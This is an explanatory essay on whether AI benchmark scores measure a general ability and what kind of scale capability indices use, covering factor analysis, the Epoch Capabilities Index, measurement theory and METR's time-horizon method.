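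Desai and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't remove the general dimension before comparing concepts. Their open models ranged from 0.5 billion to 685 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), so the largest models will probably beat the smallest at both reasoning and knowledge, which could hide real differences between the two. The study shows that these benchmarks don't separate reasoning from knowledge in this population of models, but it doesn't show that the two are the same ability.

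### Correlations without a general ability

The psychologist Godfrey Thomson pointed out in 1916 that overlap between tests can produce a positive manifold, in which all the tests correlate positively, without any general ability. Suppose performance depends on $N$ small elements, such as particular facts and techniques. Each model has a level on every element, unrelated to its levels on the others. Each test uses a random 80% of the elements, and a model's score is the sum of its levels on them.

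Two such tests share about 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the elements. If each element has a variance of 1, each test's scores have a variance of $0.8N$, and the covariance between two tests is $0.64N$. Their correlation is

$$\frac{0.64N}{\sqrt{0.8N \times 0.8N}} = 0.8$$

Twelve tests like this would have a first component with about 82% of the total variance, very close to what Zhu found.

The correlations between tests don't help to distinguish Thomson's account from Spearman's, because both accounts can predict the same table of correlations. In Thomson's account, if one test uses a share $p_j$ of the elements and another uses $p_k$, their expected correlation is $\sqrt{p_j p_k}$. This has the same form as Spearman's one-factor model, with $\sqrt{p_j}$ as the loading, even though Spearman assumes a general ability and Thomson assumes thousands of unrelated elements.

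A model's total over all the elements can fairly be called its general ability, but that total is a summary and doesn't cause the model's scores. In Thomson's account, a developer can only improve particular elements, and improving 50 elements that a test doesn't use leaves the score on that test unchanged. In Spearman's account, raising *g* would raise the expected score on every test that reflects it. The two accounts therefore predict the same correlations but different effects from changing a model.

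An overlap of 80% sounds high for tests as different as physics questions and office work. Some overlap is plausible, since nearly every benchmark requires a model to understand the question and follow instructions. Companies also train models on similar collections of internet text, as Krakauer notes. This could make the elements correlate, and then the tests would need much less overlap to produce the same result.

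Mutualism, which van der Maas and colleagues proposed in 2006, is another way to get a positive manifold. Abilities start out independent but help each other develop. A child who reads well can learn more mathematics from a book, for example. In a very simple version, a model's coding skill is $a$ plus half its mathematical skill, and its mathematical skill is $b$ plus half its coding skill, where $a$ and $b$ are unrelated and vary equally. Solving the two equations makes coding proportional to $a + b/2$ and mathematics proportional to $b + a/2$. Their correlation is

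$$\frac{\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}}{1 + \tfrac{1}{4}} = 0.8$$

If skills strengthen one another, as mutualism proposes, training a model to code would also make it better at mathematics. An experiment that found improvement on untrained tasks therefore wouldn't establish a general ability. It would count against the view that every skill has to be trained separately, but mutualism could still explain the result.

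### Release date and model size

Height and vocabulary correlate strongly among children aged five to twelve because older children are taller and know more words. Release date and model size could have a similar effect on benchmark scores. If release date explains half the variance on each of two benchmarks, it produces a correlation of 0.5 between them even if nothing else connects them. An observed correlation of 0.79 would fall to (0.79 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.58 after adjusting for release date.

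In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) adjusted for model size in the scores of 4,395 models on 19 groups of questions from BIG-Bench Hard, a benchmark that includes logical puzzles, sarcasm and counting objects. The mean correlation between groups was 0.64. It fell to 0.48 after Kearns removed the part of each score that a model's number of parameters could predict. Size therefore explains some of the positive correlation between groups, but much of it remains.

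Kearns argues that the general factor is illusory. In an ordinary factor analysis, the first of five factors accounted for 72% of the shared variance and correlated with model size. In Kearns's preferred analysis, which includes model size and transforms the scores to fit an S-shaped curve, the three largest factors accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%.

The results don't support Kearns's explanation. When Kearns transformed the scores but left size out, the three largest factors explained 41%, 37% and 14% of the variance, almost the same split as with size included. The transformation seems to have broken up the dominant factor, with size adding very little. A similar transformation had the opposite effect in Zhu's analysis, raising the first factor's share from 74.5% to 91.8%. The share of variance that one factor explains therefore depends a lot on decisions unrelated to the models.

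Companies rarely publish parameter counts for recent commercial models, so Zhu adjusted for release date instead. Release date accounted for about half the variance in the first factor's scores. Adjusting for it reduced that factor's share of the common variance from 74.5% to 59.6%, but the 95% interval for the change ran from a 5-point rise to a 33-point fall. When Zhu kept only one configuration of each model, the share fell by 24 points. Release date therefore probably inflates the general factor, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

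Whether to adjust for release date depends on the purpose. Newer models are better partly because of real advances in training, and the adjustment removes the effect of those advances, which someone charting progress since 2023 would want to keep. But someone choosing between two models released in the same month can't rely on a correlation that comes mostly from comparing old models with new ones.

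Krakauer looked for changes in the general factor over time. On four benchmarks, the first component accounted for 92% of the variance among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, and 64% among four models from September 2024 onwards. Krakauer suggests that models trained for reasoning had begun to specialise. But both samples are small, and with only four models the first component must account for at least a third of the variance whatever the data. The fall to 64% is therefore at most a reason to check again with a larger sample.

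### Prediction without a cause

People who use an index can accept most of these objections and keep using it. Krakauer distinguishes psychometric *g*, a statistical summary of scores, from psychological *g*, a real capacity that causes them. An index requires only psychometric *g*. A model's average score on eleven of Zhu's benchmarks predicts its score on the twelfth fairly well, whether Spearman or Thomson is right.

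This seems like a good defence of the index for models similar to those already tested, but it's less convincing when developers change how they train models. Epoch AI describes two worlds that would produce much the same benchmark scores. In the "deep" world, a single ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, and improving it makes a model better at everything. In the "contingent" world, there are many separate abilities, and developers have to work on each one. Scores still rise together there because customers want models that can do many things, and companies pay for all the necessary training.

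Benchmark scores may rise together because they depend on one underlying ability, or only because companies train their models for everything. An index would work in either case as long as companies kept doing so. If a company trained a model only for coding, the model's index would still be a good guide to its mathematics under the first explanation, but a poor one under the second.

Epoch AI considers Claudiness a bit of evidence for the contingent world. Anthropic concentrated on agentic coding, and its models didn't become exceptional at advanced mathematics without extra work. Developers' heavy spending on specialised training data is probably better evidence, since they would have less reason to buy it if every improvement carried over to everything else. But specialised training might still improve many other skills.

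One way to find out would be to test models on unusual tasks that their developers hadn't prepared them for, and see whether the scores still followed the general factor. Epoch AI points out that this is difficult because outsiders don't know what the models saw in training, so they can't tell which tasks are unusual.

### Profiles of several abilities

The ADeLe Team, a group of researchers who want to replace single scores with profiles, has a more basic objection, which is that factor analysis finds only abilities on which models differ. If every model in a sample reads English equally well, reading English explains none of the variance and never appears as a factor, although almost every task needs it. The same is true of an ability that no model has. The factors can therefore change with each generation of models, while the structure of human abilities is much more stable.

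An alternative is to define the abilities before looking at any scores. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature* in 2026) does this with 18 scales for what a task demands, including logical reasoning, attention, and knowledge of different sciences. A written rubric for each scale explains how to rate a question from 0 (no demand) to 5 or more. According to *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026), the first version covers 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, for a total of 289,944 ratings.

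Researchers can use the ratings to plot how often a model succeeds at each level of a demand. One simple estimate of the corresponding ability is the level where the model's success rate falls to 50%. Suppose one question needs hard logic and very little chemistry, and another needs the reverse. A model that is strong in logic and weak in chemistry should pass the first and fail the second, but someone who knew only its overall score of 70% would have no reason to expect different results.

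Zhou and colleagues trained a predictor for each of 15 models, using the demand ratings to estimate whether the model would answer a question correctly. The average AUC was about 0.82 on new questions from familiar tasks and about 0.80 on tasks the predictor hadn't seen. GPT-4o was the most predictable model, at 0.88 and 0.85. The small drop on unfamiliar tasks is impressive, since a benchmark average can't be used to predict which new questions a model will get right.

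Some of this gain comes from rating the questions at all rather than from using 18 scales, since a single difficulty rating would also help predict which questions a model gets right. The ADeLe Team claims that adding its other scales improves substantially on using any one alone. This is plausible, but the AUC figures alone don't show how much each scale contributes.

The ratings can also show what a benchmark tests. For each of 14 benchmarks, the team compared the abilities its makers claimed it measured with those the ratings suggested it measured. Nine had no overlap, and the highest overlap was 40%, for a science benchmark called SciBench. This comparison depends on the rubrics, which could define an ability badly.

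Good predictions don't prove that the 18 abilities exist as separate things inside a model, and much the same doubt applies to a general factor. The team says the initial choice of scales isn't very important, provided researchers build predictive models and select the most useful dimensions. But if several lists would predict about equally well, researchers can't tell from prediction alone which list is correct.

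Profiles also have practical drawbacks. Someone has to write rubrics and rate thousands of questions, and the tests must include enough questions at each level of each demand. The published predictions cover models no newer than OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 family, so they need to be repeated on current agents. A buyer with 18 numbers for each model still has to decide how to weight them.

A compromise is to estimate a few abilities from benchmark scores with a multidimensional version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Each model gets an estimate for each ability, and each benchmark gets a difficulty and a weight for each ability. One reason to do this is to compare models with people. Most people score very well on abstract visual puzzles and close to chance on graduate science questions, while many models do the opposite. A single index can't represent both patterns, because it has to rank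 either the person or the model higher.

In 2026, researchers fitted a statistical model with four abilities, which predicted left-out scores better than one with a single ability. But the data included only 6% of the possible pairs of test-taker and benchmark, and many different sets of abilities fitted them equally well. Repeated runs agreed on what the four abilities were only after the researchers added assumptions, such as that each new AI model in a family is probably better than the last. One of the four abilities was based mainly on old question-answering benchmarks that nobody had run on recent AI models, so it may reflect which tests were popular in which years more than any separate ability.

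## Order, intervals and ratios on a capability scale

Even if one ability explains most of the differences between models, an index of that ability might support only a ranking. People usually also want to know whether a new model is a big improvement or a small one, and whether progress is speeding up. Both questions are about the size of the gaps between scores, and the answers can depend on the scale.

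Suppose a company releases one model a year, and four successive models score 27%, 50%, 73% and 88% on the same benchmark. A tester could also report each result as odds (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) or as log-odds (the natural logarithm of the odds).

| Model | Score | Log-odds | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 27% | −1 | 0.37 |
| Second | 50% | 0 | 1 |
| Third | 73% | 1 | 2.7 |
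| Fourth | 88% | 2 | 7.4 |

The score rises by 23, 23 and 15 points, so progress seems to slow. The log-odds rise by 1 each time, so progress seems steady. The odds rise by about 0.6, 1.7 and 4.7, so progress seems to accelerate. Each column can be calculated from either of the others, so all three contain the same information. In every column, each model does better than the last, but the relative sizes of the improvements depend on which column is used.

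### Stevens's scale types

In 1932 the British Association for the Advancement of Science asked a committee of physicists and psychologists whether it was possible to measure sensations such as loudness. After seven years they still disagreed. Stevens (1946), a Harvard psychologist, replied in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* that there are several kinds of scale, which differ in how freely the numbers can be changed without losing what they represent.

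| Scale | Permitted changes | What carries information | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Any relabelling that keeps different things different | Same or different | Numbers on football shirts |
| Ordinal | Any change that keeps the order | Order | Finishing places in a race |
| Interval | Multiplying by a positive number and adding any number | Order and differences | Degrees Celsius |
| Ratio | Multiplying by a positive number | Order, differences and ratios | Length in metres |

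Patrick Suppes, Duncan Luce and others later developed this into the representational theory of measurement, which starts from relations that people can observe. We can lay two rods side by side to see which is longer, or join them end to end. The theorist looks for numbers that reproduce these relations, so that a longer rod gets a larger number and two joined rods get the sum of their numbers. The theorist must then prove that such numbers exist and work out how freely they can be chosen. For rods, only the choice of unit is free, so length has a ratio scale.

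On this theory, a statement about measurements is meaningful if its truth doesn't change under any permitted rescaling. "Today is twice as hot as yesterday" is true in Celsius if the temperatures are 20 and 10 degrees, but false in Fahrenheit, where they are 68 and 50, so it isn't meaningful on an interval scale. "It warmed up as much this week as last week" is meaningful, because equal rises in Celsius are also equal in Fahrenheit. For example, 10, 20 and 30 degrees Celsius are 50, 68 and 86 in Fahrenheit, where both rises are 18 degrees.

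If the four benchmark scores only rank the models by ability, then converting percentages to odds is a permitted rescaling, because it preserves the order. The claim that the fourth model is more able than the third is then meaningful, but the claim that progress slowed in the last year isn't, because rescaling can change which gap between scores is larger. Percentages do support ratio claims about the benchmark items themselves. A model that solves 20% of the items solves twice as many as one that solves 10%, but that doesn't mean it has twice the ability.

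### How physicists got a temperature scale

*Inventing Temperature* (Chang, 2004) describes a similar problem that physicists once had with thermometers. An instrument maker could mark the levels for freezing and boiling water on a tube and divide the space between them into 100 equal parts. But mercury and alcohol thermometers made this way disagreed between the two marks. Where mercury stood at 50, alcohol stood at about 44, so at least one of the liquids must have expanded unevenly. To find out which, someone had to warm both liquids in equal steps of temperature, and checking that the steps were equal required a thermometer they already trusted.

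In 1772 Jean-André De Luc tried to avoid this by mixing water. He assumed that mixing equal weights of freezing and boiling water would give a temperature halfway between the two, and he found that mercury thermometers came closest to showing it. But his method works only if the same amount of heat warms water equally at every temperature, which nobody could check without a reliable thermometer.

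In the 1840s, Victor Regnault set a more modest test, requiring thermometers of the same type to agree with each other. Mercury thermometers failed because, above 300 degrees, those made from different kinds of glass could differ by several degrees. Air thermometers agreed closely even when he filled them with air at different densities. This gave physicists a good reason to prefer air without first knowing any true temperature. It didn't prove that air expands evenly, since instruments of the same type can share an error.

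William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, then found a definition that didn't depend on any fluid. An ideal heat engine takes in heat at one temperature and gives off a smaller amount at a lower one. In 1854 Thomson defined the ratio of the two temperatures as the ratio of the two amounts of heat. Nobody can build an ideal engine, but the theory also predicts how a slightly non-ideal gas behaves, so Thomson and James Joule could measure a gas's departure from the ideal with ordinary thermometers and use the results to correct the scale. Physicists broke the circle by repeatedly using imperfect instruments to improve a theory and then using the theory to correct the instruments.

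Theory alone did not determine which temperature scale to use. The absolute scale Thomson proposed in 1848 is, in modern terms, a logarithm of the later Kelvin scale, so the steps from 200 to 400 kelvin and from 400 to 800 kelvin are equal on it. Neither scale depends on a particular fluid, but the later one agreed closely with the air thermometers physicists already used.

AI testers have several instruments that give different sizes for the same gap, but no theory like Thomson's. They rely mostly on a statistical method from educational testing.

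### Item response theory

A student who gets 60% on a hard exam may know more than one who gets 80% on an easy exam. Item response theory (IRT) allows for this by estimating the difficulty of the questions and the ability of the students together. In its simplest version, named after the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch, the chance that a person of ability $\theta$ answers an item of difficulty $d$ correctly is

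$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta - d)}}$$

The chance of a correct answer depends only on the gap between ability and difficulty. The link function, here the logistic curve, converts this gap into a chance. A gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Chess ratings work the same way, with the opponent's strength in place of the item's difficulty. A player rated 100 Elo points above an opponent should score about 64%, whether they are both beginners or both masters.

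Items also differ in how sharply they separate strong from weak candidates, so many versions of IRT give each item a slope. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) uses this version, but with whole benchmarks in place of single questions. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the expected score of model $m$ on benchmark $b$ as

$$\text{expected score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}}$$

where $C_m$ is the model's capability, $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty and $\alpha_b$ is its slope. For example, WeirdML, a set of unusual machine learning tasks, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. A model with a capability of 140 should score 39% on WeirdML and 25% on ARC-AGI. At 150 it should score 59% and 72%. Going from 20% to 80% takes about 35 points of capability on WeirdML and only 13 on ARC-AGI.

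### How the ECI puts models on one scale

The index can compare two models that have never taken the same test, provided that other models' scores link the tests they took. Suppose for simplicity that every benchmark has a slope of 1. On an old benchmark, model A scores 27% and model B scores 50%, so B is one unit above A. On a new benchmark, B scores 12% and model C scores 50%, so C is two units above B and therefore three above A.

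The capabilities, difficulties and slopes are unknown, and the scores are noisy. Epoch AI estimates all the unknowns together by finding the values that best fit the scores, without using release dates or computing power. A model needs at least four scores that aren't close to 0% or 100%, because a score near either limit reveals little about how far the model is from the benchmark's difficulty. The current index uses 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) developed the method on 179 models and 38 benchmarks. It had 1,324 scores, about 19% of the possible model-benchmark pairs, so the estimates depend heavily on the links between models.

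Benchmark scores can't determine the capability scale's unit or zero. Adding 7 to every capability and difficulty leaves the gaps between them, and so every predicted score, unchanged. Doubling every capability and difficulty while halving every slope also leaves the predicted scores unchanged. Ho and colleagues fixed the zero and the unit by giving one benchmark, WinoGrande, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On that scale, GPT-5 had a capability of 2.65 and the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet had 1.81.

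The published index instead sets its scale with two models. Epoch AI stretches and shifts the raw estimates so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* specifies the medium setting for GPT-5. Rescaling the older estimates in the same way would make a gap of 0.84 equal to 20 points and give GPT-4, with an estimate of 1.60, a score of 125. The two anchor models have no margin of error because their scores are fixed by definition, and the interval for any other model describes its position relative to them.

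The ratio of two ECI scores is therefore meaningless. If the anchors were set at 30 and 50, GPT-5's score would be 1.67 times that of Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead of 1.15 times. Epoch AI's *FAQ* does describe the scale as linear, so that in theory a jump from 100 to 110 is as "impressive" as one from 140 to 150. In Stevens's terms, this is a claim that capability has an interval scale.

### Lewis's objection

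*General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that nobody has an interval scale for AI capability. It concludes that benchmark scores, Elo ratings, the ECI, prediction error and time horizons are all "numerical gestures toward, not readings of, whatever is really going on".

He divides the problem into two steps. The first goes from a score to what the test measures, such as skill at answering maths questions, and the second goes from that to what people care about, such as being good at maths. Ranking people requires only a fairly loose connection at each step. If one person scores 6 out of 10 on a maths test and another scores 4, the first is probably better at maths. Comparing the sizes of gaps requires both connections to be close to exact. Sprint times come close to meeting this requirement, because someone who takes 20 seconds to run 100 metres is about half as fast as a professional. Nobody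 has a comparable scale for how good someone is at football, although almost everyone would rank Zinedine Zidane above the average professional.

Lewis argues that the link function creates the ECI's intervals. The step from 27% to 50% is as large as the step from 73% to 88% only because Epoch AI assumes a logistic curve. He compares this with older IQ tests, whose makers created equal gaps between scores by ranking people by total score and then spreading the ranks along a bell curve.

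The table uses the four models from the opening example to show how much the link function matters. It gives the size of each step under four links, with the first step set to 1. The complementary log-log curve rises slowly from 0% and approaches 100% quickly, and the log-log curve is its mirror image.

| Link function | First to second | Second to third | Third to fourth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 1 | 1 | 0.65 |
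| Logistic | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Complementary log-log | 1 | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Log-log | 1 | 1.24 | 1.41 |

Whether capability appears to grow steadily, slow down or speed up depends on the curve used to relate benchmark scores to capability, and results from a single benchmark cannot determine which curve is right.

Lewis considers a second assumption more serious. The ECI lets benchmarks differ in difficulty and slope, but requires their curves to have the same basic shape. Suppose each benchmark could have its own curve $F_b$, with the only condition that more capable models score higher. Someone could then replace every capability $C$ with $h(C)$, where $h$ is any increasing function, and adjust the curves to match:

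$$F_b(C) = F_b\big(h^{-1}(h(C))\big)$$

Every predicted score would stay the same, so no data could distinguish the two versions. What remains is close to Mokken scaling, a method psychologists use when they don't want to assume a particular curve. It can rank people by ability but can't measure the gaps between them.

Lewis also suspects that benchmark makers adapt their tests to the models they expect to separate, which would affect apparent trends in the ECI.

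### Testing the link function with more benchmarks

Lewis considers the choice between logistic and other common links relatively minor. He points out that ECI scores correlate at about 0.97 with the models' ranks, so a plot looks much the same when ranks replace the scores, even though this removes the intervals.

The correlation between two indices is a poor guide to whether they agree that progress is speeding up. Numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, for example, have a correlation of 0.97 with their own squares. Suppose one index rises steadily from 0 to 1 over ten years and another is its square. The two rank everything the same way, but the second rises by 0.25 in the first five years and 0.75 in the next five, so it shows progress tripling in speed while the first shows steady progress.

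However, Lewis's claim that the link creates the intervals is too strong once there are several benchmarks, because some links fit the combined data better than others. Suppose the same four models take a harder benchmark and score 5%, 12%, 27% and 50%, rising by 7, 15 and 23 points. With a straight-line link, the last step is about two thirds the size of the first on the easier benchmark and more than three times its size on the harder one. Changing the slope wouldn't remove this mismatch, because it stretches all the steps on a benchmark equally. With the logistic link, all the steps are equal on both benchmarks, so a single set of capabilities explains all eight scores.

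Enough real data can settle the question this way. According to Lewis, chess officials switched from a link based on the normal curve to a logistic one because weaker players beat stronger ones more often than the normal curve predicted. AI benchmark data are much noisier. Ho and colleagues compared the logistic link with a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%, and found that the logistic link accounted for 86.4% of the variance and the straight line for 86.8%. With either link, the predicted scores were typically off by about 10 percentage points, enough to hide most of the difference between the curves. So the data could in principle have contradicted the logistic link and haven't, but so far they aren't precise enough to confirm it.

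The assumption that all benchmarks share one shape is harder to defend, particularly because the ECI uses only each benchmark's overall score. Suppose half the items in a benchmark are fairly easy and half are very hard, with difficulties of −3 and 3, and each item follows Rasch's formula. A model's score rises from 45% to 55% when its capability goes from −1 to 1, and from 63% to 87% when its capability goes from 2 to 4. Both are gains of two units, but a logistic curve fitted to the whole benchmark would make the second look more than three times as large as the first. Other benchmarks would correct some of this error if they didn't have similar gaps in difficulty.

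Epoch AI could apply Regnault's test by dividing its benchmarks into two groups, building an index from each, and checking whether the two agree about which gaps between models are large. Ho and colleagues did something similar when they refitted their index 100 times, leaving out a random selection of benchmarks each time. The estimated rate of progress had a median of 0.54 units a year, and 95% of the estimates fell between 0.43 and 0.64. This suggests that the average rate is fairly stable, but two indices could agree on the average rate and still disagree about particular gaps. The refits also share benchmarks, so they are more likely to agree than indices built from two separate groups.

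### Whether the Rasch model gives true intervals

Some psychologists think a test can have real intervals if it fits Rasch's simpler model, in which all items have the same slope. People can measure length by joining rods end to end, but they can't join two abilities. The psychologists rely on a proof by Luce and Tukey, in *Simultaneous Conjoint Measurement* (1964), that measurement doesn't require such joining if two factors together produce an outcome that people can put in order.

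Suppose the four models take a test that is only slightly harder than the original one, and score 12%, 27%, 50% and 73%.

| Model | Original test | Slightly harder test |
|---|---|---|
| First | 27% | 12% |
| Second | 50% | 27% |
| Third | 73% | 50% |
| Fourth | 88% | 73% |

The second model gets the same score on the harder test as the first model gets on the original, so the improvement from the first model to the second exactly offsets the added difficulty. The improvements from the second to the third and from the third to the fourth each exactly offset the same added difficulty, so all three improvements are equal. This argument uses the change of test as the unit of measurement, and it doesn't require a logistic link or any other particular curve.

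Deriving interval scales from the order of scores requires the scores to follow certain rules. One is independence: if one test is harder than another for one model, it is harder for every model. Another is double cancellation. If model 2 on test 1 does at least as well as model 1 on test 2, and model 3 on test 2 does at least as well as model 2 on test 3, then model 3 on test 1 must do at least as well as model 1 on test 3. If these rules and some technical conditions hold, each model and each test can be given a number so that the differences between model numbers and test numbers reproduce the order of the scores. Those numbers form interval scales. In Rasch's model, the chance of success depends only on ability minus difficulty, so the chances always follow the rules.

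This argument doesn't apply to the ECI as it stands, because the ECI's slopes differ between benchmarks. ARC-AGI is harder than WeirdML for a model at 140 but easier for a model at 150, which violates independence. A 10-point gain also multiplies a model's odds by about 2.2 on WeirdML and 8.2 on ARC-AGI. Lewis concludes that slopes remove the simple meaning of an interval. That seems right for the unit, but gaps can still be compared, since a 10-point gain raises the log-odds twice as much as a 5-point gain on either benchmark. Unlike the argument from offsets, this comparison relies on the logistic curve.

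Lewis thinks it would be difficult but possible to assemble benchmarks with equal slopes. He warns against selecting benchmarks because they fit the model and then citing the fit as evidence for the model.

Joel Michell, a psychologist who has long criticised his colleagues for assuming, without testing, that abilities are quantities, has a more basic objection to the Rasch model. If items were perfectly precise, everyone whose ability was above an item's difficulty would pass it and everyone below would fail. A person who passed ten items would rank above one who passed nine, but nobody could say by how much, because the model derives its intervals from the randomness in people's answers. Michell finds it strange that removing error from a test should destroy the measurement.

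Lewis's partial answer is that an item with a sharp threshold shows only whether someone is above or below it, while an item with a smooth curve can show how far away they are. A sharper threshold therefore doesn't necessarily improve the measurement. This answer works only if the randomness is part of having an ability, and not just noise from tired students or badly worded questions.

Borsboom and Zand Scholten (2008), in *The Rasch Model and Conjoint Measurement Theory from the Perspective of Psychometrics*, also question how much the mathematical similarity establishes, partly because conjoint measurement starts with an order that people can observe, while the chances in Rasch's model are theoretical quantities inferred from passes and failures. Testers can't give a person the same question a thousand times and expect a fresh attempt each time, but they can with a language model, so they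 could estimate its chances directly and check the rules one by one. This seems to be an advantage of testing machines, although running enough models on enough items would be expensive.

Even a perfect result would leave a choice between two scales, like the choice between Thomson's two temperature scales. If the difference between ability and difficulty reproduces the order of the scores, so does the ratio of $e^{\theta}$ to $e^{d}$, which is the odds of success. The four models improve by equal amounts on the first scale and by equal multiples on the second, where each is about 2.7 times as strong as the last. A reply under Lewis's essay, *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, makes the same point, that linear progress in Elo or ECI is exponential progress in different units. The question of which pattern is the true one may have no answer. But if a fifth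 model improved by only half a log-odds unit, its improvement would be a smaller addition on the first scale and a smaller multiple on the second.

Lewis's second step remains a problem in any case. The Rasch model would give intervals in the log-odds of answering benchmark questions correctly, but equal gains in log-odds need not be equal gains in capability. He gives two examples where they probably aren't. An autopilot may be useless until it is right 99.99% of the time, so the last fraction of a percent matters most. A system that makes scientific discoveries could be transformative at a success rate of 1%, and further gains would matter less. But both examples are about usefulness, and someone could consistently hold that ability grew steadily while its usefulness jumped.

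Lewis makes a good case that the ECI hasn't established an interval scale for capability in general, but that doesn't make every comparison of gaps arbitrary. He accepts that people can sometimes order gaps without a scale. Most would agree that the United States differs much more from North Korea than from Iceland in how democratic it is, though they would struggle with closer cases. For AI, *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* suggests putting sample outputs from different models side by side, which gives readers something besides the index to judge the gaps by.

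### Whether ordinal scores can be averaged

Stevens concluded from his scale types that a mean requires at least an interval scale, and that someone with only ordinal data should use the median. Suppose one company made the first and fourth of the four models, and another made the second and third. The second company has the higher average score, 61.5% to 57.5%, but the first has the higher average odds, 3.9 to 1.9, and they tie on average log-odds at 0.5. If the scores only order the models by ability, there is no fact about which company's models have the higher average ability. Stevens admitted, however, that researchers who broke his rule often got useful results.

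Researchers who evaluate search engines have recently argued about whether to enforce the rule that only scores on an interval scale should be averaged. One common measure, reciprocal rank, is 1 divided by the position of the first useful result, so first place scores 1 and second place scores 0.5. Ferrante, Ferro and Fuhr (2021) argued in *Towards Meaningful Statements in IR Evaluation* that many such measures aren't interval scales, because their possible values aren't evenly spaced. They proposed replacing the values with evenly spaced ones before averaging.

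Changing the spacing between positions on a scale can reverse a result. Suppose one search engine puts the first useful result in position 1 for one query and position 10 for another, while a second engine puts it in position 2 both times. The first engine has the higher average reciprocal rank, 0.55 to 0.50. If the score instead falls by 0.1 with each position, from 1 at the first to 0.1 at the tenth, the second engine has the higher average, 0.90 to 0.55.

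Moffat (2022) replied in *Batch Evaluation Metrics in Information Retrieval* that the values don't need to be evenly spaced if there is an outside reason for choosing them. In his view, a score represents how useful a list of results is to the searcher. If a useful result in second place is worth half as much as one in first place, 0.5 is the right value, and averaging the scores gives the average usefulness. Even spacing would imply that a user loses as much when a useful result drops from first to second place as when it drops from ninth to tenth, which seems less plausible. Ferrante, Ferro and Fuhr published a response defending their position.

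Moffat seems right that even spacing alone doesn't make a scale meaningful. But his defence applies only where somebody has a reason for the values chosen, and a formula like 1 divided by the position may have become popular mainly because it is simple.

In 1953 the statistician Frederic Lord imagined a professor who sells football shirt numbers from a machine. The first-year students complain that their numbers are too low, and a statistician settles the matter by calculating a mean, although shirt numbers are only labels. Many readers took this as a refutation of Stevens. *A Reanalysis of Lord's Statistical Treatment of Football Numbers* (Zand Scholten and Borsboom, 2009) answered that the students were asking whether the machine was biased towards low numbers, not which players the numbers identified, and that the mean is a sensible measure of that bias. So the same numbers can have different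 scale types, depending on the question being asked.

This applies to benchmark averages. If two benchmarks have 100 items each, a model's average percentage is the share of the 200 items it solved, and testers can compare these shares directly. But anyone who uses the same average to measure ability must assume that ability has an interval scale, which Lewis disputes.

Some comparisons of averages are valid even on an ordinal scale. If one company's two models score 27% and 88%, and another's score 50% and 95%, the second company has both the better weaker model and the better stronger model. Its average will be higher in percentages, odds, log-odds, or any other scale that keeps the models in the same order.

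## Expressing capability as human working time

Measuring capability in hours seems to avoid the problem of choosing a scale, because a four-hour task takes twice as long as a two-hour task and people know roughly what an hour of work is. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), by Thomas Kwa, Ben West and colleagues at METR, introduced a measure in this unit called the time horizon. An AI system's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that the system completes 50% of the time.

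An outside unit also helps when the tests change. Nobody can forecast how the models of 2027 will score on benchmarks that don't exist yet, as *interpreting the metr time horizons post* points out, but human time applies to tasks from any test. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, call this approach "capability anchoring". They trace it to the Lexile Framework, which expresses reading ability on a scale that also rates texts. However, METR needs a human time for every task, so it can't pool dozens of existing benchmarks as the ECI does.

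Time is measured on a ratio scale, so an eight-hour horizon is twice as long as a four-hour one. That alone doesn't make the system with the longer horizon "twice as capable". Whether it is depends on how the time a task takes humans relates to the task's difficulty for AI systems.

### From 228 tasks to one number

METR's suite for Time Horizon 1.1, the version it used for most of 2026, has 228 tasks: 66 very short ones, 157 from a collection called HCAST, and five long AI research tasks from RE-Bench. The shortest takes a person one second, and the longest takes between 20 and 30 hours. Each task has a program that scores the result.

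The professionals who supply the human times average about five years' experience. METR generally gives them the same instructions and tools as the AI systems, and asks them to work as fast as they can. About four people typically attempt each task. METR ignores the failed attempts and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person needs two hours and another eight, the task counts as four hours. An arithmetic mean would give five hours, and on METR's data it would raise the average times by about 25%. For 29% of the tasks, METR has no valid human times and uses an expert's estimate instead.

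The AI system attempts each task on its own, usually six or eight times, and the scorer marks each run as a pass or a fail. METR then fits a curve for the chance of success on a task of human time $t$:

$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

This is the logistic curve from item response theory, with the logarithm of human time in place of difficulty. When $t$ equals $h$, the chance of success is 50%, so $h$ is the 50% time horizon. The slope $\beta$ determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. A system with a horizon of four hours and a slope of 1 should pass 80% of its runs on one-hour tasks and 20% on 16-hour tasks.

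Many tasks are closely related, so METR groups them into 79 families and gives each task a weight of 1 divided by the square root of its family's size. A family of 16 tasks therefore counts as much as four unrelated tasks.

### Other success levels

Solving the formula for $t$ gives the horizon at any success rate $p$:

$$t_p = h\left(\frac{1}{p} - 1\right)^{1/\beta}$$

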